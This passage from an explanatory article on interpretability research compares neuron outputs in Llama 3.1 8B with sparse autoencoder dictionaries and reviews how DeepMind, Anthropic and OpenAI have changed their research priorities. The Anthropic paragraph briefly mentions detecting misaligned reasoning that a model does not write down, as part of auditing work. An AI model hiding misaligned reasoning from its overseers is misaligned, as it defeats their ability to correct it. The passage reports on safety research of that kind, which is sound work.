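Here hⱼ is the activation of neuron j in an earlier layer, and wⱼ is the fixed vector it writes. The last term has the same form as an autoencoder's decoder. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so this ready-made dictionary has about 229,000 directions halfway through the model. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes the sum easier to interpret.

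But the sum is far less sparse than a top-k code. If 320 neurons per layer mattered, as in Goodfire's experiment on Qwen, 16 layers would contribute about 5,000 terms, while a top-k autoencoder might use 64. The attention outputs also carry information from other tokens, which no neurons label.

Even if neurons were clean, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so 229,000 neuron directions cannot all be perpendicular. Their outputs must overlap unless most neurons write nearly the same few things. A dictionary could still help separate them, although someone who can explain a behaviour through neurons may not need to read the residual stream.

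### What the laboratories do now

When Google DeepMind's team published its negative results in 2025, it said it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. That December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with experiments to measure progress. Sparse autoencoders can still be useful for such work, but they have to compete with probes and prompts.

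Anthropic's interpretability team has changed direction too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A complete dictionary of features, which was central to the old aim, is less important to this work. The team already uses its natural language autoencoders for this work in audits.

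OpenAI's researchers were still using large top-k autoencoders in their 2025 persona study. Later that year, Leo Gao and colleagues published work on training the language model itself to have sparse circuits, so that no separate autoencoder is needed to find them. Arora's group cites this work as an alternative to learned dictionaries.
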